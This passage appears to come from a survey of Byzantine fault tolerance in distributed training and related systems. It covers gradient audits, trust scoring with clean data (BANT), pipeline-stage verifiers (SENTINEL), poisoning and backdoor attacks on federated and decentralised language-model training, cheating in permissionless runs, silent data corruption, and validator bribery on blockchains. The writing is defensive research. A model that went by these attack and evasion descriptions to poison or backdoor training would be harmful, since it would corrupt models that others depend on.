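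4. A validator recomputes its target's gradient, instead of computing a new one of its own, and compares the result with the published hash.
5. If a validator reports a mismatch, all peers repeat the computation. They ban the target if it cheated, and the validator if the accusation was false.

If seven of 16 peers are Byzantine and each step has two validators, an honest validator checks a given cheating peer in about 7.5% of steps. A peer that cheats in every step therefore has about a 2% chance of lasting 50 steps. A peer that cheats less often lasts longer but does less damage. Gorbunov and colleagues proved a limit on the expected number of times Byzantine peers can cheat before they are banned, so the harm does not keep adding up as it can with robust aggregation alone.

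In tests on CIFAR-10, seven of 16 peers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked in every step. The others usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With two validators, which used an eighth of the computing power, the model regained its earlier accuracy after every attack tested. One validator was enough for every attack except that of Baruch and colleagues, which hides false gradients within the normal spread of honest ones. By comparison, DRACO would need 15 copies of every gradient to withstand seven dishonest peers.

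The protocol still needs an honest majority, partly because some disputes can't be settled by recomputing. If one peer claims that another never sent its data, nobody else can tell which of them is lying. The protocol then lets a peer remove the other, but only by leaving too. Each removal eliminates at least one Byzantine peer and at most one honest one. If seven of 16 peers were Byzantine, at least two honest peers would remain, but nine Byzantine peers could remove all the honest ones.

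Newcomers must compute correct gradients for some time before their work counts. This limits Sybil attacks because an attacker's influence then depends on its computing power, however many identities it uses.

### Signed evidence

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, describe audits whose results can convince nodes that took no part in them. Their system, PeerReview, is for distributed systems in general, and it works as follows:

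1. Each node keeps a log of everything it receives and sends. With every message, it includes a signed hash that commits it to the whole log up to that point.
2. The recipients forward these signed hashes to other nodes.
3. From time to time, an auditor asks for the log and checks it against the hashes. A node that keeps different logs for different neighbours will have signed hashes that contradict each other.
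4. The auditor then runs a copy of the node's program on the logged inputs. If the outputs differ from those in the log, the signed log is proof of misconduct that any other node can verify.

A node that ignores requests leaves no such proof, since its messages may just be late. Other nodes only suspect it until it responds.

One honest auditor is enough to expose a dishonest node, so f + 1 nodes are enough where a protocol such as PBFT needs 3f + 1. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that auditing works even if 90% of the nodes fail together. By their formulas, their system, PeerReview, needs 12 messages per request for f = 2, compared with 92 for PBFT. They had built the system but had not yet published measurements of it.

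PeerReview uses fewer resources than PBFT because it only provides evidence of a wrong result after the damage is done, whereas PBFT prevents the wrong result. Late evidence may be acceptable in training, where the group can return to a saved copy of the model, but not if a node has deleted every copy of a document or detectors have already let an intruder in.

Replaying a log also cannot show whether the inputs were true. Haeberlen and colleagues mention a storage node that falsely reports a full disk. Similarly, a dishonest intrusion detector could record an invented reading and then follow the protocol correctly.

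### When honest results differ in the last digit

DRACO, random audits and PeerReview all compare results exactly. But computers round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, while adding the two 0.4s first gives 101. Different chips may add long lists of numbers in different orders, so honest workers could send gradients that differ in the last digit and have completely different hashes. DRACO might find no majority, and an audit might get an honest peer banned.

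The nodes can avoid rounding differences by using identical hardware and software, or by fixing the order of every operation, which may slow them down. But requiring identical software conflicts with Castro and Liskov's advice to vary it so that one flaw does not expose every node. Alternatively, the checker can accept small differences, but a dishonest node can then submit false results within the tolerance. This usually gives it much less room than a robust rule does, because rounding differences are tiny compared with the differences between honest gradients from separate data, which a robust rule has to tolerate.

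### Trust scores from a small clean dataset

A server can test whether an update is useful even when it isn't allowed to see the hospital records needed to recompute the gradient. In *FLTrust* (2020), one of the best defences in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the server computes its own update from a small clean dataset and gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction.

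Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, developed this idea into BANT, or "Byzantine antidote", which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 as *Bant*. They designed it to work even if most workers are Byzantine. The server tries out each update separately and measures how much it lowers the error f̂ on the clean examples:

$$s_i=\hat f(x_t)-\hat f(x_t-\gamma g_i).$$

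Here x is the list of parameters, gᵢ is the gradient from worker i and γ is the step size. The worker's weight combines its past record with this result:

$$w_i^{t}=(1-\beta)\,w_i^{t-1}+\beta\,\frac{\max(s_i,0)}{\sum_j\max(s_j,0)}.$$

The server takes a weighted sum of the gradients, leaving out any that would raise the error. The past record matters because an honest node's gradient from a small batch sometimes raises the error by chance.

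Suppose the model has one parameter, currently at 10, the error on the clean examples is ½x², and the step size is 0.1. Three honest workers send gradients of 9, 10 and 11, and four Byzantine workers send −10. The average of all seven is −1.4 and the median is −10, so both would move the parameter the wrong way. In BANT's test, each honest gradient lowers the error from 50 to about 40, while −10 raises it to 60.5. With equal starting weights and β = 0.5, BANT ignores the four Byzantine gradients and moves the parameter to 9.3.

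The proof for BANT covers only convex error functions. A variant, AutoBANT, searches for the set of weights that most reduces the error on the clean dataset, and its proof also covers neural networks. Both error bounds include a term that depends on how much the honest workers' data differ and another that shrinks as the clean dataset grows. A third version, SimBANT, scores workers by how closely their models' predictions match those of the server's model.

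Molodtsov and colleagues tested the methods on heart recordings from five hospitals, with 10,000 to 20,000 from each. The server had only 100 clean recordings, taken from a public collection. The models had to recognise atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases found. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | No attack | 2 of 5 hide lies in the normal spread | 3 of 5 use false labels | 4 of 5 reverse the honest gradient |
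|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Centred clipping with nearest-neighbour mixing | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| FLTrust | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| BANT | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| AutoBANT | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| SimBANT | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

BANT and SimBANT kept working when four of five hospitals were Byzantine. BANT was clearly better than mixing even when only two of the five were Byzantine, which is the only fair comparison because no setting of mixing is meant for a dishonest majority. AutoBANT has a stronger proof than BANT but did much worse when three hospitals used false labels. BANT's rounds took about 12% longer than plain averaging's.

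The method can also catch honest mistakes. *The search for an antidote to Byzantine attacks* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, a university involved in the work, gives the example of poorly trained doctors who label data incorrectly. If all hospitals made the same labelling mistake, DRACO's copies would reproduce it, but correctly labelled clean data could reveal it.

But the clean data must resemble the honest workers' data. In the earlier seven-worker example, the best parameter was 10 for the data of workers 1 and 2 and 0 for the data of the other five. If the best parameter for the server's clean data is also 0, BANT drives the parameter to 0. This is right if workers 1 and 2 are lying. If they are honest and workers 6 and 7 are lying, the best value is 4, and BANT's result has an average error 8 above the minimum, compared with 2 for the best compromise without clean data. A hospital whose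 patients have a condition missing from the clean recordings could lose its influence in the same way.

Molodtsov and colleagues criticise earlier methods for requiring a representative sample of every device's data, which would undermine the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect. BANT requires only that the server's clean dataset be similar to the devices' data. The size of the clean dataset had little effect in their tests, but a server with no data from the devices cannot easily check how similar the two are.

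Clean data also don't protect against backdoors, because they don't contain the trigger.

### Models split by layers

A large model may not fit on one machine, so pipeline parallelism gives each machine a few consecutive layers, called a stage. Each machine receives intermediate results, called activations, from the previous stage, processes them and passes them on. After the last stage, gradients travel back through the machines.

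Several machines usually hold copies of the same stage, but each processes different text. Their activations therefore differ even when all the machines are honest, and each set goes to a particular machine in the next stage, so there are no parallel results to average. An error can also grow from stage to stage until an honest machine in a later stage appears to be at fault.

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted verifiers between the stages. Recomputing everything would take up half of the machines, and random audits may be too slow, because some attacks ruin a model within a few steps. The verifiers instead check whether each message looks normal for its stage:

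1. During a warm-up with only honest workers, each verifier learns a running average of the activations and gradients that pass through it.
2. It then measures how far each new message is from this average in four ways, such as the average difference per entry and the share of entries with the opposite sign.
3. It flags a message whose distance is unusual compared with recent ones. For example, if the median distance is 1.0 and the middle half lie between 0.8 and 1.2, the usual starting rule flags anything at or above 1.6 or at or below 0.4.
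4. It tells later verifiers to disregard oddities caused by the flagged message, so that they do not blame honest machines.
5. It bans a worker after five violations, or at once for an extreme one. A long run of normal messages reduces the count.

They trained a language model with 600 million parameters on 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious at each attacked stage. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text:

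| Attack | Detection (F1) | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 94% | 7.68 | 3.84 |
| Gradients replaced by random values | 100% | 9.60 | 3.82 |
| Gradients with noise in the normal spread | 88% | 4.18 | 3.94 |
| Gradients reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
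| 1% of gradient signs flipped | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |

SENTINEL caught the attacks that would have ruined the model, most of them within about ten steps. It missed some gradient attacks completely. Dolatabadi and colleagues emphasise that these did limited harm, but a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 still means about 19% higher perplexity. SENTINEL also caught an attacker that imitated the verifier's running average while slowly drifting away from it.

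The largest test used a model with 4 billion parameters and 176 workers. SENTINEL caught 69% of the malicious workers, and 95% of those it flagged were malicious, for an F1 score of 79.6%. The final loss was 3.714, compared with 3.668 without an attack. Outdated activations caused more false alarms with a model of 1.2 billion parameters, where five of every eight workers SENTINEL flagged were honest.

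The proof shows that the harm from undetected messages is at most proportional to the detection threshold, provided that fewer than half of the workers at every stage are malicious. Random assignment makes this likely only when stages are large. For 16 stages of 100 workers, the formula allows 492 malicious workers out of 1,600 with 99% confidence. For 16 stages of eight workers, the size used in the main tests, it gives no guarantee at that confidence level.

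SENTINEL is not designed to stop backdoors, and *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who controls a single stage can plant one.

### Trust in the checker

An intruder who takes over BANT's server can choose the clean data or replace the model. SENTINEL depends on every verifier, an honest warm-up, and honest machines at the first and last stages. Random audits and signed evidence spread the checking over many nodes, so no single node has to be trustworthy. But auditors must be able to repeat the work, which usually requires access to the data.

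Relying on a few trusted checkers can still be worthwhile if they are easier to protect than the workers. An organisation can guard a few machines in its own building more easily than hundreds that belong to strangers. A verifier in SENTINEL needs only an ordinary processor, and BANT's server needed only 100 recordings. Ren and colleagues showed that fully protecting even a few sensors can make a network considerably more secure.

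## Evidence from systems in use

Operators can record an attack only if they notice it, and they publish only part of what they notice.

### Phones that train a shared model

Google and Apple have used federated learning to train models on their customers' phones, for example to predict the next word or to recognise speech. Laboratory studies of attacks on federated learning commonly assume that 20% to 50% of the devices are dishonest. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) considered this unrealistic in *Back to the Drawing Board*. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, had about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control about 250 million phones to reach 25%.

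An attacker who breaks into phones can make them send any update. Shejwalkar and colleagues judged that such an attacker might realistically capture up to 0.01% of devices, and that one who only feeds the software false data might reach 0.1%. Laboratory experiments usually assume a share of at least 20%, which is 2,000 times the first estimate and 200 times the second.

Cost is the main reason for these low figures. At about $25 per phone, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, and 25% would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious software working as the app changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker with that many phones could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. They based the shares on surveys and discussions among specialists, not on counts of captured phones, and two of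 the four authors worked at Google.

They then simulated training with these shares of attackers. The networks had between 1,000 and 34,000 devices, of which the server chose 25 to 50 in each round. With plain averaging, the accuracy was:

| Task | No attack | False data on 0.1% of devices | False updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
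| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |

The paper reports inconsistent losses for the handwritten characters. Its introduction gives the figures in the table, but its results section gives about 5 points for false data and 2 points for false updates.

Simple defences did better. When the server shortened every long update to a fixed length, attacks by up to 1% of devices reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. MultiKrum and the trimmed mean did about equally well but needed more computation. In a longer test, 0.1% of devices sent false updates for 5,000 rounds. Accuracy fell by nearly 5 points when the server only shortened updates, but did not fall with MultiKrum or the trimmed mean. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, the applications in use in 2021 had none of these defences and just averaged the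 updates.

These results come from simulations with realistic settings, not from recorded attacks. The simulations cover only attacks that lower general accuracy, so they provide little evidence about backdoors. The good results for plain averaging depend on the small number of devices per round. If 0.01% of devices are dishonest and the server picks 50, only about one round in 200 includes a dishonest device. Google has since published figures for training with 6,500 devices per round, where nearly half of all rounds would include one at the same rate of dishonesty. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves found that choosing more devices makes false updates more effective against plain averaging, though not noticeably against the other rules.

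The latest account of Google's own system comes from Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. It concerns privacy and contains no record of poisoning, but the new design changes what a dishonest phone can do. Phones used to compute gradients themselves. They now upload encrypted training examples, and the training takes place in enclaves, protected areas of a processor whose contents the operator cannot read:

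1. The phone checks a public log that lists the programs allowed to process its data.
2. It encrypts its examples, ties them to that list and uploads them.
3. A key service, which itself runs in enclaves, gives the decryption keys only to the listed programs.
4. These programs compute the gradients, train the model and release only results to which they have added noise for privacy.

A captured phone can therefore no longer send an invented gradient. It can still send invented examples, but these did less harm in the simulations, even with ten times as many dishonest devices. The design also reduces the need to trust the server, because outsiders can inspect the programs in the log. But Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current enclaves have known security weaknesses.

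The system used data from 17.8 million uploads for a Japanese language model. Nobody at Google can read the uploads, so nobody can check them for signs of poisoning. The older system also hid individual phones' updates from the server. These privacy protections make an absence of reported attacks hard to interpret. The finished model's accuracy may not reveal an attack either. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it would have reached 85% without the attack.

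### Chips that compute wrongly without warning

Some machines in a company's own data centre send false results although nobody has attacked them. One cause is silent data corruption, in which a chip computes something wrongly and reports no error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) lists radiation, software bugs and hardware faults as causes of this corruption. In large systems, engineers have traced it to defects in individual chips that produce errors only at certain temperatures or levels of use. A chip with such a defect can pass its factory tests and later behave as a Byzantine node.

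*LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites two rates of silent data corruption in large training runs. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to such corruption, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while Gemini was being trained. Both figures are rough and date from 2023 or 2024, and operators have published little since.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that Meta's run used 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions, mostly from faulty processors or memory. Silent corruption caused six of the interruptions, about 1.4%. Over the 54 days of the run, that is roughly one event per chip every 400 years. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one about every day and a half.

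The true rate is probably higher, because Meta's six cases include only corruption that stopped the job and that engineers traced to its source. A chip that slightly distorts its gradients might not stop the job, and engineers might not trace the corruption to it.

Error-correcting codes, which repair flipped bits in memory, do not catch these errors. Google's engineers looked for faulty machines by repeating computations that should give identical results and checking which machine's answer differed. They also tested idle machines for defects. Large clusters regularly save copies of the model and keep spare machines ready, but these measures help only after someone has noticed a fault.

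Researchers have proposed checks that run during training. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes a method that looks for suspicious changes to the parameters and then recomputes the latest step. *TrainSDC* (2026) tests a detector that repeats part of the computation and checks for unusual growth in the model's internal values. The detector caught 71% of the faults injected into one small language model and 63% of those injected into another, with one false alarm in 1,628 steps. It caught about four in five faults that altered 100,000 numbers, but only about two in five that altered ten. Injected faults may also differ from those of real defective chips, so an operator cannot use these percentages to work out how many faults are missing from its own records.

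### Aircraft, spacecraft and submarines

Designers of flight controls have taken Byzantine faults seriously since the SIFT project of the 1970s. The flight control systems of the Boeing 777 and 787 tolerate these faults. SAFEbus, a data network on the 777, also tolerates them, with only about a microsecond of added delay.

In a well-documented case from May 2008, technicians were preparing the Space Shuttle for mission STS-124 when one of its four main computers began to disagree with the other three. Seconds later, a second one did too. None of the computers was faulty. A cracked diode in a unit that passed data to them had caused them to read the same signals differently. The unit behaved like the traitorous commander in the Byzantine generals' problem, although the fault was accidental.

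Engineers also observed Byzantine errors while testing the US Navy's Virginia-class submarines. The errors occurred rarely and irregularly, which makes such faults hard to reproduce and easy to misdiagnose. An operator who replaces a part after an unexplained disagreement may never learn whether the fault was Byzantine.

Digital signatures do not fully protect against electrical faults of this kind. If a signed message is sent on a weak signal, some receivers may read the signature as valid and others as invalid, so they disagree about whether to accept the message even though nobody forged a signature.

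### Training runs open to strangers

Early training runs over the internet admitted only approved participants. Four runs in 2025 and 2026 let outsiders join without individual approval:

| Run | Parameters | Who could join | What outsiders contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B (2025) | 1.2 billion | anyone with an internet connection | updates to the whole model |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | anyone with suitable hardware | the model's attempts at practice problems |
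| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | anyone with at least eight high-end chips | updates to the whole model |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | anyone whose machine passed the admission checks | computation for the middle layers |

Templar-1B paid participants in digital tokens according to how useful their updates were, using the scoring described in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025). A validator measures how much each update lowers the model's error on sample data, much as BANT does. It can test only a few participants per round, so it also keeps a running rating of each.

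Payment gives participants a reason to cheat even if they don't want to damage the model. Participants can see each other's updates, so one could copy another's update and submit it before the deadline, or register twice and send the same update under both names. To prevent this, the system assigns each participant their own data. An update from a participant who trained on their assigned data should lower the error on that data more than on other data. A copied update should show no such difference on average, so the copier's score drifts towards zero.

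The payment formula also discourages fake identities by squaring the scores. If ten computers working together earned a score of 10, their owner's share of the rewards would be based on 100. If each registered separately and scored 1, the total would be 10. The deterrent works only if combining the computers raises the score enough.

Before averaging, the system scales all updates to the same length, so no participant can control the model by sending one huge update. Lidin and colleagues write that this greatly reduced the impact of Byzantine participants, but do not say how many there were. They acknowledge that the system remains vulnerable to malicious behaviour the scoring does not detect.

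*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports using the same scoring system to train the model of that name on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. At least 70 participants contributed. On average, 24.4 submitted updates in each step and the system accepted 16.9, so it left out nearly a third. Reasons for rejection included suspected copying, poor quality and failed technical checks. The system also accepted at most 20 updates per step and deliberately kept a few participants in reserve. The share left out is therefore not a rate of cheating, and it cannot include cheats that fooled the validator.

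The finished model performed about as well as models of similar size that companies had trained in data centres. This makes large-scale sabotage of its general ability unlikely, but ordinary tests would not reveal a backdoor.

Rewards can cause problems even without an attacker. In an older project on the same blockchain, Bittensor, the first system for training language models paid only the winner. According to *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), this encouraged participants to hoard their models. The new design pays each participant in proportion to the work done.

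INTELLECT-2 avoided the problem of false gradients by computing all of them on trusted machines. Outsiders only ran the model on mathematics and programming problems, and the trusted machines learned from the results. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, list several ways in which an outsider might save effort, with a check for each:

- A worker might use a smaller or altered model. It must therefore submit a compact record of the model's internal values, which a trusted validator recomputes.
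- A worker might write answers with a small model and use the large one only to produce this record. The validator looks for words that the large model would have been unlikely to choose.
- A worker might cut answers short. An answer must therefore reach the maximum length or end where the model gave stopping a probability above 10%.
- A worker might pick easy problems. A formula based on the worker's address and the step number therefore determines the problems, and the validator can repeat the calculation.

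The validator can check a finished answer up to 100 times faster than a worker can write it, because it processes all the words at once. The comparison tolerates small rounding differences between chips that would make an exact match fail. As with other random audits, the validator doesn't have to check everything. These checks establish that a worker ran the right model on the right problems. The list covers cheats that the designers anticipated and doesn't show how many they caught.

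Pluralis-8B relied more on controlling who joined. Over its 40 days, 330 outside machines took part, and there were 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Avraham and colleagues describe a central service that checks each machine's speed and identity and verifies that it runs an unmodified copy of the software. The service then issues a short-lived signed pass, so the operator can exclude a machine by not renewing its pass.

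Outsiders never handled the first or last layers, and only the operator's machines averaged the parameters. But those machines used a weighted average rather than a robust rule, so a machine that passed the admission check and then sent false parameters could in principle have shifted the result. The operator had no direct access to outsiders' machines and had to judge them from their reports and their traffic with other machines. The arrivals and departures are therefore good evidence that the system can cope with machines that disappear, but much weaker evidence that it can cope with machines that send false information.

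### Blockchains and validators who follow profit

Proof-of-stake blockchains are the largest deployment of Byzantine agreement, and they secure hundreds of billions of dollars. In a blockchain, machines called validators agree on the order of transactions in a shared ledger. Many blockchains use quorum protocols related to PBFT, which work as long as fewer than a third of the validators are Byzantine.

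Anyone can create many identities, so the protocol requires a fixed deposit, called the stake, for each validator. This limits how many fake identities an attacker can use as validators, but it does not ensure that validators are honest. If there are 100 validators with a stake of $1 million each, the protocol tolerates 33 Byzantine validators, and an attacker needs $34 million to exceed that limit.

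A validator that signs two conflicting blocks leaves proof of its misconduct, and the protocol can confiscate its stake. This penalty deters a validator only if it would lose more than it could gain by cheating. *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo, 2026) therefore drops the assumption that most validators are honest. In its model, up to a third of the validators are Byzantine, and the others do whatever earns them the most, including taking bribes. The results are theorems about this model, not observations of a live blockchain.

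With 100 validators, 33 of them Byzantine, a block needs 67 signatures. Two conflicting blocks must share at least 34 signers, so at least one profit-seeking validator must sign both. The attacker has to pay that validator roughly the value of its $1 million stake and also loses the stakes of the 33 Byzantine validators. But the amount the attacker could gain by spending the same coins twice has no fixed limit, so the threat of confiscation may not be enough to prevent an attack.

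Avarikioti and colleagues solve this by having the users of the blockchain do more:

1. A user's software forwards every signed block it receives to full nodes, which store the ledger but do not vote.
2. It waits for twice the longest possible message delay.
3. It accepts the block only if no conflicting block has arrived in the meantime.

They proved that two honest users then never accept conflicting ledgers, whatever the validators do. An attacker who pays for conflicting blocks can still make users' software stop accepting new blocks, and the design includes no way to recover. The proof also requires a known limit on message delays and at least one honest full node that is always online and that every user can reach, though nobody needs to know which node it is.

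The user's software must also recalculate every transaction, because profit-seeking validators might all agree to sign an incorrect block, such as one that spends coins nobody owned. The software can detect the error because the ledger contains all the data needed for the calculation. A group of intrusion detectors has no comparable record for checking whether an attack is under way.

Validators can also do harm by leaving transactions out. Suppose users offer $1,000 in fees for the next block, which its 67 signers will share equally, and 33 signers are Byzantine. Leaving out transactions worth c dollars costs the 34 profit-seeking signers 34c/67 dollars in total. The attacker can compensate them from its own share of the remaining fees, which is 33(1,000 − c)/67 dollars, as long as

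$$34c < 33(1000-c), \quad\text{or}\quad c < 492.5.$$

The attacker can therefore suppress nearly half of the fees in every block, forever, without spending any of its savings. To be sure of inclusion, a single transaction would have to offer about 97% as much in fees as all the others combined.

Users who stay offline too long may also be deceived by a false history. Validators who have withdrawn their stake no longer risk losing it, so they may sell their signatures for such a history. A returning user cannot tell the false history from the real one, even with the help of an honest full node. Avarikioti and colleagues proved that users keep their full protection only if they return while the old validators' stake is still at risk.

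Public ledgers record some of these kinds of misconduct much better than others. If a validator signs two conflicting blocks, its signatures prove that it did so. Suppressing a transaction leaves no such proof, because a missing transaction may have arrived late or offered too low a fee. A bribe paid outside the blockchain does not appear in the ledger.
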